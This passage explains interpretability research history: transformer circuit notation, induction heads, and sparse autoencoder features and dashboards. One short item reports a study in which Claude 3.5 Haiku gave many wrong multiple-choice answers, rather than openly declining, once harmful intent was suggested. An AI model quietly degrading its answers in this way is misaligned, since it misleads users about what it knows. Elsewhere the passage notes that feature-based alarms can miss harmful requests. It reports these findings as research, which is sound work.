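Here x is the pixel's brightness and S is the score. The background pixels in MNIST images are zero, so the map is zero there whatever the network does, and even random slopes produce a map in the shape of the digit. Adebayo and colleagues found that some maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, which does not depend on the network.

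A weight diagram is made without an input image, so its structure can't come from one. This is a strong defense of the curve diagrams, but structure can have other sources, such as the constraints researchers put on feature visualizations. Voss and colleagues show that expanded weights across several layers often form smooth shapes like electron orbitals, which they say they don't know how to interpret. Multiplying the layers together may produce some of this smoothness, and doing the same in a network with random weights would show how much.

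*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends this kind of comparison for the whole field. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon and found apparent responses to photographs of people, because they had not corrected for the number of tests they ran. The paper collects evidence that several interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders and automated circuit searches, can find plausible explanations in random networks. It also warns that a trained network may have several mechanisms that can each produce the same behavior, so different explanations may fit equally well. Researchers can't choose between those explanations by comparing the trained network with a random one.

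### What later researchers kept

Later researchers kept much of the thread's vocabulary, including "features", "circuits" and "polysemantic". An essay in the later Transformer Circuits Thread cites the original thread's "motifs", patterns of connection that recur within a network, as reasons to expect larger structures. Anthropic also kept some of the informal format, asking readers of its *Circuits Updates* to treat the results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

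Researchers also kept trying to read algorithms directly from the weights. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) points out that a connection between two features on one text might not hold on another. Its transcoders are networks that imitate part of a language model using many features, only a few of which are active at once. They let researchers study connections between features independently of any particular input, much as the curve diagrams do.

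The demand for stronger hypotheses has had some effect. Lee and colleagues judge that claims in mechanistic research are now weakly to moderately falsifiable more often than those in the work that Leavitt and Morcos criticized. But they add that manipulating a proposed feature often changes several behaviors at once or produces different results on similar inputs.

The biggest change was in what researchers try to label. The thread examined InceptionV1 one unit at a time. By the time of *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025), researchers widely accepted that most units in language models are polysemantic, and many were using sparse autoencoders to look for features instead. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applies sparse autoencoders to InceptionV1. It uses the same kind of circular plot as Cammarata and colleagues to show additional curve detectors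 in the gaps between the original ten. These detectors are directions spread across several units, so a search through single units could not have found them.

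## A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits: notation as explanation

The Circuits team could draw much of what it found in InceptionV1. Less of a language model can be drawn, and Olah's next team, at Anthropic, made its first progress on these models by rewriting the network's arithmetic. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) reverse engineered some very small transformers, using equations that describe the same computation as the usual ones but group the terms so that a person can read them.

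Any computation can be written in many ways, and transformers are usually described in the way that runs fastest on a computer. Elhage and colleagues looked for the way that is easiest to reason about. They studied models with at most two layers that contained only attention, the part of a transformer that copies information between positions. GPT-3, a large language model of the time, had 96 layers and many ordinary neurons in addition to attention.

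### The residual stream

Each layer of a transformer updates the list of numbers at every position by adding its own result to what is already there. After two layers, the list is

x₂ = x₀ + (what layer 1 added) + (what layer 2 added)

where x₀ is the list that the token started with. Many researchers called this running list an embedding, which suggests that it describes the token at that position. Elhage and colleagues preferred the term "residual stream" because they believed the list often carries information about other tokens too, such as "doctor" in the list for "her" in "The doctor took off her coat".

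"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" describes the residual stream as a communication channel. The stream does no computation itself, and layers exchange information only by adding to it and reading from it. For example, layer 2 might write in directions that only layer 9 reads, and the information stays there unless another layer removes it. A researcher can multiply the output weights of layer 2 by the input weights of layer 9 to get the direct connection between them. This direct route has no thresholds along it, unlike the paths behind the expanded weights in the Circuits thread, which could mislead because they ignored the thresholds of the units in between.

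Halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the neurons in earlier layers that communicate through the residual stream outnumber its dimensions by about 100 to 1. This is a major reason Elhage and colleagues traced separate paths through the stream instead of trying to interpret its contents directly.

### Where a head looks and what it copies

An attention layer contains several heads, each of which copies its own kind of information. The standard description stacks the heads' results and multiplies the stack by one large matrix, which makes the heads look dependent on one another. Elhage and colleagues split this matrix into one block per head and showed that each head in effect adds its output to the residual stream independently.

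Each head has four weight matrices, for what researchers call queries, keys, values and outputs. The first two affect the result only through their product, and so do the last two:

W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K

W_OV = W_O W_V

The ᵀ means rows and columns are swapped. The QK matrix determines which positions the head attends to. It gives each earlier position a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The OV matrix determines what the head copies from those positions. If a head at "her" gives 0.7 of its attention to "doctor", it adds 0.7 times what W_OV extracts from "doctor", plus smaller contributions from the other positions.

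Calculating attention with the two-matrix version would be very slow. Its only purpose is to let people study where a head attends separately from what it copies.

### One layer as a sum of paths

With these pieces, the whole one-layer model fits in one line:

scoresᵢ = W_U W_E tᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ Aʰᵢⱼ W_U Wʰ_OV W_E tⱼ

- scoresᵢ is a list with one score for every token that could come after position i. Researchers call these scores logits.
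- tⱼ is the token at position j, written as a list with a 1 in that token's place and 0 everywhere else.
- W_E is the embedding matrix, which turns a token into its starting list x₀.
- W_U is the unembedding matrix, which turns the final list into scores.
- h runs over the heads, and j runs over the positions up to and including i.
- Aʰᵢⱼ is the share of its attention that head h pays from position i to position j.
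- Wʰ_OV is the OV matrix of head h.

The article uses a more compact form:

T = Id ⊗ W_U W_E + Σₕ Aʰ ⊗ (W_U Wʰ_OV W_E)

Here T is the transformer, Aʰ is the full table of attention amounts for head h, and Id means that nothing moves between positions. The symbol ⊗ pairs an operation across positions (on its left) with one on the list at each position (on its right).

Every term is a path from tokens to scores. The first term goes straight from the current token to the output, so it can only capture which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Each of the other terms goes through one head. The product W_U Wʰ_OV W_E in that term is a table showing how much each token raises or lowers the score of every next token if the head attends to it. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the table has about 2.5 billion entries, but a researcher can search it for the largest ones.

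Some of these entries are easy to understand. The software that splits text into tokens may keep "Ralph" as one token after a space but split it into "R" and "alph" at the start of a paragraph. Elhage and colleagues found heads that attend from a fragment such as "R" back to a complete word such as "Ralph" and raise the score of "alph" as the next token.

The equation also explains a strange kind of mistake. Suppose a head puts half its attention on "keep" from both "in" and "at", and its OV table adds 2 to the scores of "mind" and "bay" when attention to "keep" is full. The head then correctly adds 1 to the scores for "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", but it also adds 1 for "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". This happens because its attention depends on the first two words, while the values in its OV table depend on the first and third. Elhage and colleagues often found such bugs,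 though they did not measure how much they hurt the model's performance.

### From 13 paths to 169

Before anyone rearranges it, the one-layer model is a product of three factors: the embedding, the attention layer and the unembedding. The middle factor is itself a sum. It has one term for what stays in the stream unchanged and one for each of 12 heads, so multiplying out gives 1 + 12 = 13 paths. A second layer brings in another factor with 13 terms:

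(1 + 12) × (1 + 12) = 1 + 24 + 144 = 169

One path skips both layers, 24 go through a single head, and 144 go through a head in the first layer and then one in the second.

In the product, the numbers that pass from one factor to the next have no obvious meaning. A researcher could rotate the residual stream's coordinates and adjust the matrices to match, and the weights would look completely different while the model's outputs stayed the same. A path starts and ends at tokens, which have names, and multiplying its matrices together removes the coordinates in between. A researcher can also consider each term of a sum separately. In a one-layer model, deleting a head that adds 1 to the score of "mind" lowers that score by 1, whatever the other heads do.

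Elhage and colleagues ran a two-layer model repeatedly with its attention patterns held fixed, and measured how much worse its predictions became without the 144 of its 169 paths that pass through two heads. The difference was small, so they set those paths aside and concentrated on the other 25, especially the heads in the second layer.

This shortcut matters because the number of paths grows very quickly. An attention-only model with 12 heads in each of 96 layers would have 13⁹⁶ paths, or about 10¹⁰⁷. Nobody could read them all, so in a large model the expansion is useful only if researchers can find the few paths that matter.

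The sum also takes the attention amounts as given. A head's amounts must add up to 1, so its attention to one token depends on the other tokens in the text. In the second layer, the amounts also depend on what the first-layer heads wrote to the stream. Elhage and colleagues expanded the QK part into paths as well, to find out why second-layer heads attended to particular tokens.

### Induction heads

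"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" describes a mechanism that a one-layer model cannot have. Suppose a text mentions "Dursley", which the tokenizer splits into "D", "urs" and "ley", and later another "D" appears. At the first "urs", a first-layer head records in the residual stream that the previous token was "D". At the second "D", a second-layer head attends to the position with that record, which is the first "urs", and raises the score of "urs" as the next token. At the second "urs", the same steps raise the score of "ley".

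Elhage and colleagues call the second-layer head an induction head. It finds what followed "D" earlier in the same text, so it can repeat a name that never appeared in training, whereas a copying head in a one-layer model can only look back for tokens that often follow "D" in general.

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" first examines these heads on the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter book, but notes that one well-known paragraph cannot show how they behave in general. It then tests them on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Knowing which words usually go together doesn't help there, but the heads still attend to the token after the previous copy of the current token, so they must have learned more than common phrases.

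The team also checked the weights. If a head copies, its OV table should usually make a token raise its own score, and the team used the table's eigenvalues to summarize whether it does. A positive eigenvalue means that some mixture of tokens raises the score of the same mixture. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying heads. The induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues in both their OV and QK parts, as the proposed mechanism requires.

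The paper acknowledges that this number can mislead. In an invented example with a two-token vocabulary, attending to the first token changes the two tokens' scores by −1 and −2, and attending to the second changes them by 3 and 4. The eigenvalues are 1 and 2, both positive, yet attending to the first token lowers that token's own score. The paper relies on the eigenvalues partly because they agreed with what its authors saw when they inspected the weights.

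One figure showed how strongly each second-layer head reads from each first-layer head, and it wrongly suggested that only one first-layer head mattered. After publication, the team discovered that its software had multiplied some matrices in the wrong order. As a result, the figure measured something very specific to induction heads and filtered out most other connections, which made the model look simpler than it was. The corrected figure shows that two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens. The basic mechanism was still right, but even readers who understood the original figure learned something false about the model. The team left the original in place with a warning and showed both versions side by side at the end of the article.

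### What the equations leave out

The largest omission is the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Each neuron in these layers applies a nonlinear function to its total input, so a researcher can't simply multiply the matrices on either side of it and continue the expansion. Many attention heads also exchange information with these neurons, so the method can analyze less than a third of the parameters.

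The authors had also tried to interpret the units, with little success. The ones they could interpret were mostly about 5 percent of the way through a model and often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings. They called the omission "a major weakness of our work" and suspected that superposition made the units hard to interpret. The site's 2023 article on sparse autoencoders addressed this problem. The equations also leave out a rescaling step in each layer and most of how a transformer handles position, but these simplifications matter less.

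### An article with exercises and warnings

*A Mathematical Framework* is a very long web page. It includes a table that gives the shape and meaning of every symbol, and a figure in which readers can isolate a head and point to a word to see where the head attends. The authors also published exercises they had found useful for building their own intuition, a series of informal videos, and PySvelte, their software for making interactive figures. Colleagues tested different ways of explaining the ideas before publication.

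The authors repeatedly tell readers how much confidence to place in the paper. They call their examples of bugs "slightly cherry-picked", but say that the bugs are very common and link to unselected lists of the largest weights. They also mark some ideas as speculation. Anthropic gives a stronger warning on its *Transformer Circuit Videos* page, where it asks viewers to treat the videos like early talks to a research group and says that "errors are very possible".

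Such labels take authors little time and help readers decide what to rely on. But authors can only label doubts they have, and nobody suspected that the figure was faulty when the article came out.

The authors also used interactive displays to do the research. Two of them had built an internal website where the team could edit a text and watch the activations and attention change, and the article calls this site very important to how the team's thinking developed. Matuschak's complaint that people design explanatory figures only after the discovery therefore does not apply here.

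### A site of their own

Anthropic's team would once have submitted this work to Distill, but the journal had announced its hiatus five months earlier. According to the Transformer Circuits Thread, the team instead followed the example of David Ha, a machine learning researcher who had made websites for research projects. The team still believed interpretability benefits from interactive articles, and it could publish them on its own site without an editor's approval.

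It also lost the independent reviewers. In their place, articles sometimes carry comments and replications, an idea borrowed from Distill. Outside readers reported typos and broken links in the 2021 article, but both comments at its end are by Olah, one of its authors, so they are not independent. They are still useful, since one lists later research and the other explains the faulty figure. Some readers like the format. Willison (2025), a software developer, was delighted that two of the site's 2025 articles were web pages with working diagrams rather than PDFs.

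Since May 2023 the team has also published *Circuits Updates*, which collect smaller results in the style of a lab meeting. Anthropic still called them monthly in September 2025, but the Transformer Circuits Thread's feed lists none between late November 2025 and June 1, 2026. Some of the results are so minor that the team would probably never write them up as papers, so without the updates other researchers might not hear of them.

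Anthropic's June 2026 update contains one short item, on sparse autoencoders that describe a whole turn of a conversation at once. The usual kind describes each token separately, which can leave a researcher with thousands or millions of feature activations to read. A language model acting as judge preferred the whole-turn features as a complete description of a turn 77 percent of the time. But the item also reports that when the judge had to pick the right turn from ten, it succeeded 74 percent of the time with whole-turn features and 95 percent with token features. The item refers readers to a full paper for details.

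### A much larger article in 2026

The site still publishes long articles too. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, asked which of a model's internal representations it could put into words. They still describe the residual stream as a memory that every layer reads from and writes to. For each layer, they measured how small changes to the stream would affect the stream at the final layer, and averaged the results over a thousand prompts to get a matrix J. They then computed

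softmax(W_U norm(J h))

h is the residual stream at that layer, norm is a standard rescaling step, and W_U is the unembedding matrix, as in the 2021 paper. The result is a ranked list of words that the activations make the model more likely to produce, immediately or later.

When the team asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the words "halfway" and "done" appeared in these lists, though neither word was in the prompt or the answer. Readers can explore this example in a version of the interactive display that the team used for its research. Gurnee and colleagues say plainly that their method is approximate, that it finds only concepts that fit in a single token, and that its output is mostly noise in the first third of the model.

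This time, the team asked outside experts to respond in public. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) includes responses from neuroscientists whose theory of consciousness inspired the work, and from Neel Nanda, a co-author of the 2021 article who now leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind. Nanda replicated some of the findings on a model with public weights. Dehaene and Naccache objected that the draft they saw had not shown the sudden, all-or-nothing entry into the workspace that their theory requires. The team later added analyses that suggest something similar happens for ambiguous inputs.

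This is better than relying only on the authors' word, and readers can see the objections. But Anthropic chose the commentators, and none of them could have stopped publication the way a journal's reviewers might.

A finding can easily sound stronger when it is retold in a shorter post for a wider audience. The article reports that a model struggles with more complex internal reasoning when researchers suppress these representations, but according to Anthropic's post, Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions".

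In October, Anthropic published an improved version of the method in another of its updates, with code and an interactive demonstration.

### Why readers wanted a guide

In *A Walkthrough of A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Nanda calls the 2021 article the coolest paper Nanda had worked on, but also "very long and dense and at times confusing". So Nanda recorded a three-hour reading of it with a running commentary. Other readers wrote guides too, and new ones were still appearing in 2026. One such guide, *Circuits are all you need (or how to look inside transformers)*, says that the mathematics makes the article look scary.

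People rarely write guides to articles they don't care about, so the guides to this one are evidence of its importance as well as its difficulty. Some of that difficulty comes from the subject rather than the explanation. A reader has to learn how a transformer works and then learn a second way of describing it, which few could do quickly from any text.

Nanda's complaint is still fairly strong evidence that the exposition made the paper harder to understand, because Nanda understood the mathematics and had made major improvements to the way the draft taught it. The commentary also includes things that better prose would not have supplied, such as which parts Nanda thought were a waste of time and which ones replicate.

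The notation seems to have been clearer than the article around it. *Transformer Circuits*, a reader's guide from 2025, calls the article dense but says that treating heads as independent makes it easier to reason about a single head. This is one person's account, and nobody seems to have tested whether people who learn the new notation can predict a model's behavior better than people who learn the usual one.

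### What has held up

In Anthropic's July 2025 update, Olah revisited the framework. The team had relied on eigenvalues in 2021 because it had no way to separate features in superposition. With features, the same mechanisms are easier to describe. If X is a feature of the current token, prev(X) means X was present one token earlier, and say(X) makes the model more likely to produce X. A copying head turns X into say(X), and the first-layer head in the Dursley example turns X into prev(X). An induction head at X attends to a position with prev(X) and copies what is there.

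This version is much shorter and keeps the split between QK and OV. It also explains why the eigenvalues worked. A table that mostly turns each X into its own say(X) has its large positive entries along the diagonal, which tends to produce positive eigenvalues. Olah restated the mechanism but reported no new experiment.

In 2023, the Transformer Circuits Thread reported that individual coordinates of the residual stream have special meaning in trained models. The notation suggests that they shouldn't, because rotating the residual stream leaves the equations unchanged. The Thread's provisional explanation is that a common training algorithm adjusts each coordinate separately. The equations describe the finished network but not how training produced it.

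Attention also needed more work. By July 2025 the team had made considerable progress on MLP layers, but *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, on the Transformer Circuits Thread, describes explaining attention patterns as a major missing piece in the team's method. The 2021 equations had separated where a head attends from what it copies, but explaining where heads attend in a large model required features.

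Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to aim mainly to understand a network's mechanisms fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. The team now gives more weight to research that could help with AI safety within about 18 months.

### Who used it

Early readers singled out induction heads, the finding that people would reuse most. *Transformer Circuits*, a forum post written soon after publication, called them the signature result and praised the combination of paper and videos. It also pointed out that nobody yet knew how such simple heads could combine to produce the more complex behavior of large models. In March 2022 Anthropic published a second paper, on whether induction heads are the main way that models learn from the text in their context. Filan (2023) interviewed Nanda about both papers on a podcast.

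By February 2023, when Olah added a list of later research to the original article, several groups had reproduced the basic results on induction heads. One had tested the mechanism with a more rigorous method, and another had used the article's approach to find a larger circuit of attention heads.

The vocabulary has also become part of the field's tools and teaching. TransformerLens, a software library that Nanda created, lets researchers retrieve a model's QK and OV matrices by those names. ARENA, a training program for AI safety engineers, has its students find induction heads in a two-layer attention-only model. *[Review] A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2026) exaggerates in calling the framework the foundation of everything that followed in mechanistic interpretability, since later work on features owes much to other ideas.

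A study in Anthropic's November 2025 update applies the QK idea to a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model answered all 129 multiple-choice questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1 percent when the researchers added a sentence suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer. They traced the drop to the QK side of certain heads, where features for refusal and for detecting harm combined to reduce attention to the correct answer. Suppressing a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93 percent.

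## Sparse autoencoders in 2023: a conference paper and an interactive article compared

The equations of 2021 did not cover the MLP layers, whose units often respond to several unrelated things. In autumn 2023, two groups reported using sparse autoencoders to find more readable features in language models. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), a conventional paper posted on September 15, described the method. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a long interactive article published on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits site on October 4, described much the same method. Cunningham and colleagues posted a revised version of their paper that same day.

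### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers run a language model on a large amount of text and record the activations of one part of it. For each list of activations, x, the autoencoder computes how active each of its own features is:

cᵢ = max(0, mᵢ · x + bᵢ)

An ordinary unit works the same way: mᵢ · x is a weighted sum of the numbers in x, and bᵢ is a constant. The autoencoder then tries to rebuild x as a sum of the features' directions, f:

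x̂ = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + … + cₙfₙ

Training adjusts the weights to make this loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α(c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)

The squared term is the error in the rebuilt list. The rest penalizes the features' activations, and researchers set the penalty's strength with α. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could copy x using many features at once.

For example, suppose a layer has two units, x is (3, 4), and the autoencoder has three features with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It could rebuild x exactly by giving (1, 0) an activation of 3 and (0, 1) an activation of 4, for a penalty of 7α, or by giving (0.6, 0.8) an activation of 5, for a penalty of 5α. If the layer often produces lists that point this way, training will tend to produce a feature for them. Each direction has a fixed length of 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could shrink the penalty by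 using long directions and tiny activations.

This loss does not measure meaning, but researchers hope that the directions that keep the penalty low are also directions the language model uses and people can name. Cunningham and colleagues cited earlier theory and experiments to show that this kind of training can recover the features that generated the data. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, a later theoretical paper, concludes that the training generally fails to recover them in full except under extreme conditions.

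### A feature for Arabic script

A dictionary is the set of features that one autoencoder learns. Bricken and colleagues focused on a dictionary of 4,096 features. The first feature they examined in detail responds to Arabic script, which Persian and Urdu also use. This script accounts for 0.13 percent of the tokens in the training text but 81 percent of the tokens that activate the feature. That second share rises from 25 percent when the feature is barely active to 98 percent when its activation is above 5.

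The team also tested how the feature affects the model's output. When they removed it, the model got worse at predicting Arabic text. When they fixed it at its maximum and had the model continue a list of numbers, the resulting text matched the feature's label. These are good tests because the autoencoder learns only from the activations, not from their effect on the output. A second language model, trained from a different random start, had a very similar feature (the correlation between their activations was 0.91). No single neuron did the same job, and the closest one responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

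But the feature misses some Arabic. In five examples of the prefix "al-" ("the"), a different Arabic feature was active instead. Cunningham and colleagues found something similar with apostrophes. Removing one of their features mainly lowers the score for "s" as the next token, as in "let's", while separate features respond to the apostrophes in "we'll" and "don't".

### The two reports side by side

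| | Cunningham and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 5 | 24 |
| Language models | Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, both public | one-layer models trained for the study |
| Part studied | mainly the residual stream | an MLP layer of 512 neurons |
| Training data | 5 to 50 million lists of activations | 8 billion lists of activations |
| Human ratings | none | 412 ranges of activation, one rater |
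| Automated ratings | GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 | Claude |
| Figures | still | many interactive |
| Features on show | selected examples | every feature in 90 dictionaries |

Cunningham and colleagues studied more realistic models than Bricken and colleagues did, and one training run took less than an hour on a single graphics processor. Bricken and colleagues chose a one-layer model, which they called "the simplest language model we profoundly don't understand", partly because they could calculate a feature's effect on the output almost directly.

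To rate a feature, Cunningham and colleagues gave GPT-4 five passages that strongly activated the feature and had it write a description. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the feature's activation on every token of ten other passages. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. With 150 features per method, the autoencoder's features clearly outscored single units, random directions and two standard ways of splitting data into components. Their advantage shrank in later layers and almost vanished in the last one.

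The paper also shows the first five features of one dictionary, without selection. Their scores run from −0.11 to 0.57, and the highest-scoring feature responds to the number 5 but also, more weakly, to personal names. These results are modest given the title's phrase "highly interpretable", and including them was honest.

Bricken and colleagues said they trusted human judgment more than any metric. One of them, Adam Jermyn, scored 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. The examples came from the whole range of activations, because a neuron with several meanings can seem to have only one in its strongest examples. Jermyn gave each feature or neuron up to 14 points, based on how confident and specific the interpretation was and how well it fitted the text and the effect on the output. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, which means Jermyn usually couldn't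 form a hypothesis about a neuron.

The gap is too large to be noise, but it depends on one rater, who was also an author. After a few dozen cases, Jermyn could probably guess from the mixed examples which items were neurons, so the blinding may not have worked well. Features also did better than neurons in the automated ratings. Claude used descriptions of features and neurons to judge whether they would promote particular next tokens, and was right 74 percent of the time for features and 58 percent for neurons, where chance was 50 percent.

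The scores in the two reports are not directly comparable, because the teams used different judges, samples and kinds of correlation. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, a later post from the research group EleutherAI, points out that a low score may result from the written description rather than from the feature itself.

Cunningham and colleagues had the better comparison with other methods. They gave a model sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", which should end in "Bob". They then changed one of the names, recorded the features' activations, and copied some of them into a run on the original sentence. To change the model's predictions by the same amount, they needed to copy fewer features than components found by a standard method. Bricken and colleagues mostly compared their features with neurons, but they also used a control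 that the conference paper lacked, a language model with shuffled weights. The dictionary learned from that model contained many features for single tokens, and the team could make little sense of the rest.

Both teams said their features left a lot out. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced one layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, Pythia-70M's perplexity rose from 25 to 40, roughly as if the model were choosing among 40 equally likely next tokens instead of 25. Bricken and colleagues' main dictionary preserved 79 percent of what the MLP layer contributes to the model's predictions.

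### Ninety dictionaries to browse

The interactive article has roughly three times as much text as the conference paper, but the two differ more in what readers can inspect. Anthropic published a dashboard for every feature in the article's 90 dictionaries. Each dashboard shows passages that activate the feature at different strengths, the next tokens it makes more likely, and how removing the feature changes the model's predictions. Readers who suspect that Anthropic picked its best cases can sort the features at random and look for bad ones. Readers of the conference paper have to trust the selection or train an autoencoder with the paper's code.

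Anthropic's researchers used these pages themselves and invited colleagues to a "Feature Party" to explore them. One discovery concerned base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. A dictionary of 512 features had one feature for base64, and the dictionary of 4,096 had three. One of the three responded mainly to letters and another to digits. The team couldn't explain the third until they noticed that it responded strongly to "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. The feature picks out base64 that encodes ordinary text, which a score would not have shown.

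Bricken and colleagues used the term "feature splitting" for the way a larger dictionary breaks a general feature into more specific ones. It suggests that there may be no single correct number of features. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues reported a smooth tradeoff with no obvious best setting as they varied the penalty. In one sentence, they described this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to divide up the activations, but they did not name the idea.

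### What other researchers took up

Citation totals are a poor way to compare the reports, partly because the conference paper is cited in two ways. The proceedings of ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, list it under Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), so a count that includes only one form of the citation could miss half the total.

Later papers cite the two reports for partly different reasons. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) cites Cunningham's paper for the method, and Bricken's article for feature splitting and for how people used to evaluate autoencoders. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) cites both for the method but credits only Bricken's article with inspiring "a flurry of followup work", listing 11 examples. Researchers have since applied the method well beyond the questions either team asked. *Sparse Autoencoders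 for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, cites work on removing knowledge from models, filtering training data and searching documents.

The dashboard is probably the most copied part of the article. Neuronpedia, a public website, hosts dashboards for autoencoders from many sources, and Tian and colleagues used it for their first explorations. The format is familiar enough to have been parodied in an April Fools' post. *A Selection of Randomly Selected SAE Features* makes fun of how people interpret features and refers readers to Neuronpedia for real ones.

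In a comment published with the Anthropic article, Neel Nanda reported training an autoencoder on a different one-layer model and finding that the main results seemed to hold. Nanda also made the method easier to adopt by releasing two trained autoencoders, rough training code and a tutorial.

The two reports differed in too many other ways to credit all this to the writing and the browser. Anthropic's team had almost five times as many authors as Cunningham's group and used at least 160 times as many activations. Olah's team already had a large following. Anthropic promoted the article with an announcement, also called *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), and a plain-language post, *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*. Cunningham's group had a post on the forum LessWrong that linked to the paper.

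Both projects also grew out of an earlier Anthropic article on superposition, and the groups read each other's drafts. Hoagy Cunningham later co-authored Anthropic's 2024 follow-up, *Scaling Monosemanticity*, so it can't be clearly credited to only one of the projects.

Christopher Potts, a Stanford researcher, argues that fame mattered a great deal. In the notes to *Methodological disaster zone* (2026), a comic song about the field, Potts says that interpretability was practically synonymous with sparse autoencoders from May 2024 to March 2025, although there was little evidence that they worked better than the alternatives. Potts thinks Anthropic's ideas get attention automatically, while everyone else has to do well on a benchmark. Potts helped create a benchmark on which simple methods beat sparse autoencoders, and admits to some sour grapes. Potts also noticed that most negative results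 had little effect until well-known supporters of the method began to criticize it. This delay is hard to explain if researchers were simply following the clearest exposition or the best evidence.

Publicity also affects what people outside the field believe. Casper (2024), in *EIS XIII*, complained that Anthropic oversold its autoencoder research, and said this was partly why the investment firm a16z told the UK Parliament that recent advances had solved the problem of understanding AI models. Commenters replied that a16z was to blame, since Anthropic's researchers had said plainly that the problem was far from solved. The commenters seem to be right about a16z's claim, but people who see only the announcements are unlikely to read a caveat halfway down a long article.

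### What a dashboard can hide

A dashboard shows text that activates a given feature. This helps readers find out whether the feature responds to unrelated things, but not what it misses, because the dashboard never shows text that doesn't activate the feature.

Suppose a collection of text contains 1,000 passages about chess, and a feature responds to 100 of them and to nothing else. Its dashboard shows 20 passages, all about chess, and a reader naturally labels it "chess". The two relevant fractions are very different:

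- passages about chess among those that activate the feature: 100 out of 100
- passages that activate the feature among those about chess: 100 out of 1,000

The dashboard samples only from the 100 examples that activate the feature. Even if it showed all 100, the reader couldn't tell that the feature misses 90 percent of the chess examples. Researchers call the fraction of chess examples that activate the feature its sensitivity.

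Automated scores can have the same blind spot. Cunningham and colleagues scored features partly on random passages, but only on those in which the feature's activation varied, so the test would have excluded a passage about chess in which the feature never activated.

Tian and colleagues found a way to measure a feature's sensitivity. They gave a language model 15 passages that activated the feature and asked it to write ten similar ones. They ran the new passages through the network and counted how many activated the feature. They did not give the language model a written label, so a bad label couldn't cause a failure.

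They applied this to an autoencoder with about a million features, trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,347 features that scored 0.9 or more on the usual measure, automated interpretability, 82 (about 6 percent) responded to half or fewer of the new passages they should have responded to, and 23 responded to a fifth or fewer.

To check whether the language model had written bad imitations, annotators judged passages without knowing where they came from. They rated 79 percent of the passages that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83 percent of genuine examples. Only one of the 62 failed passages seemed unrelated. This is convincing, though at least some of the annotators were authors.

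The 6 percent applies only to the features that Tian and colleagues tested. They left out rare features and those that stopped responding when a passage was shortened, which together made up 79 percent of the features in the largest autoencoders. Most of the features they tested were quite sensitive, but average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in autoencoders with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. Researchers who want more specific features may have to accept lower sensitivity.

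One known cause of the gaps is feature absorption. If a dictionary has a feature for mathematics and another for algebra, the autoencoder can lower its penalty by leaving the mathematics feature off whenever the algebra feature is on. Something similar may explain why the Arabic feature did not fire on "al-". The network still represents the concept in such cases, but someone watching a single feature will miss it.

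This matters most to anyone who wants to use a feature as an alarm. A "harmful request" feature with perfect examples on its dashboard could still fail to activate on many harmful requests. It matters much less to someone who only wants to know whether a network distinguishes two kinds of base64.

The dashboards help with this problem in some ways, and they did not create it. Bricken and colleagues could measure the Arabic feature's gaps because software can easily recognize Arabic script. For the many concepts that software can't easily recognize, they published a second kind of page, which starts with a text and shows every feature active on each token, so a reader can see when a feature is missing. Outsiders can also use the dashboards to find faults. A commenter on Casper's post looked through Anthropic's 2024 dashboards and found that a passage about machines destroying other technology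 only weakly activated a feature for the dangers of AI.

### The dispute over credit

The two teams were generous to each other. Bricken and colleagues wrote that Lee Sharkey, who co-wrote the conference paper, and his earlier collaborators deserved credit for focusing on sparse autoencoders when Anthropic still treated them as one option among several. The larger dispute is over whether both groups belong to a community that overlooks older research.

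Saphra and Wiegreffe describe two communities. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) had been studying what language models represent since at least 2016. They had a popular workshop, BlackboxNLP, from 2018 and a track at their field's main conference from 2020. Meanwhile, Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" for research on image networks, to distinguish it from saliency maps. When Olah's group began studying language models in 2021, NLP researchers were already pursuing similar goals with similar methods.

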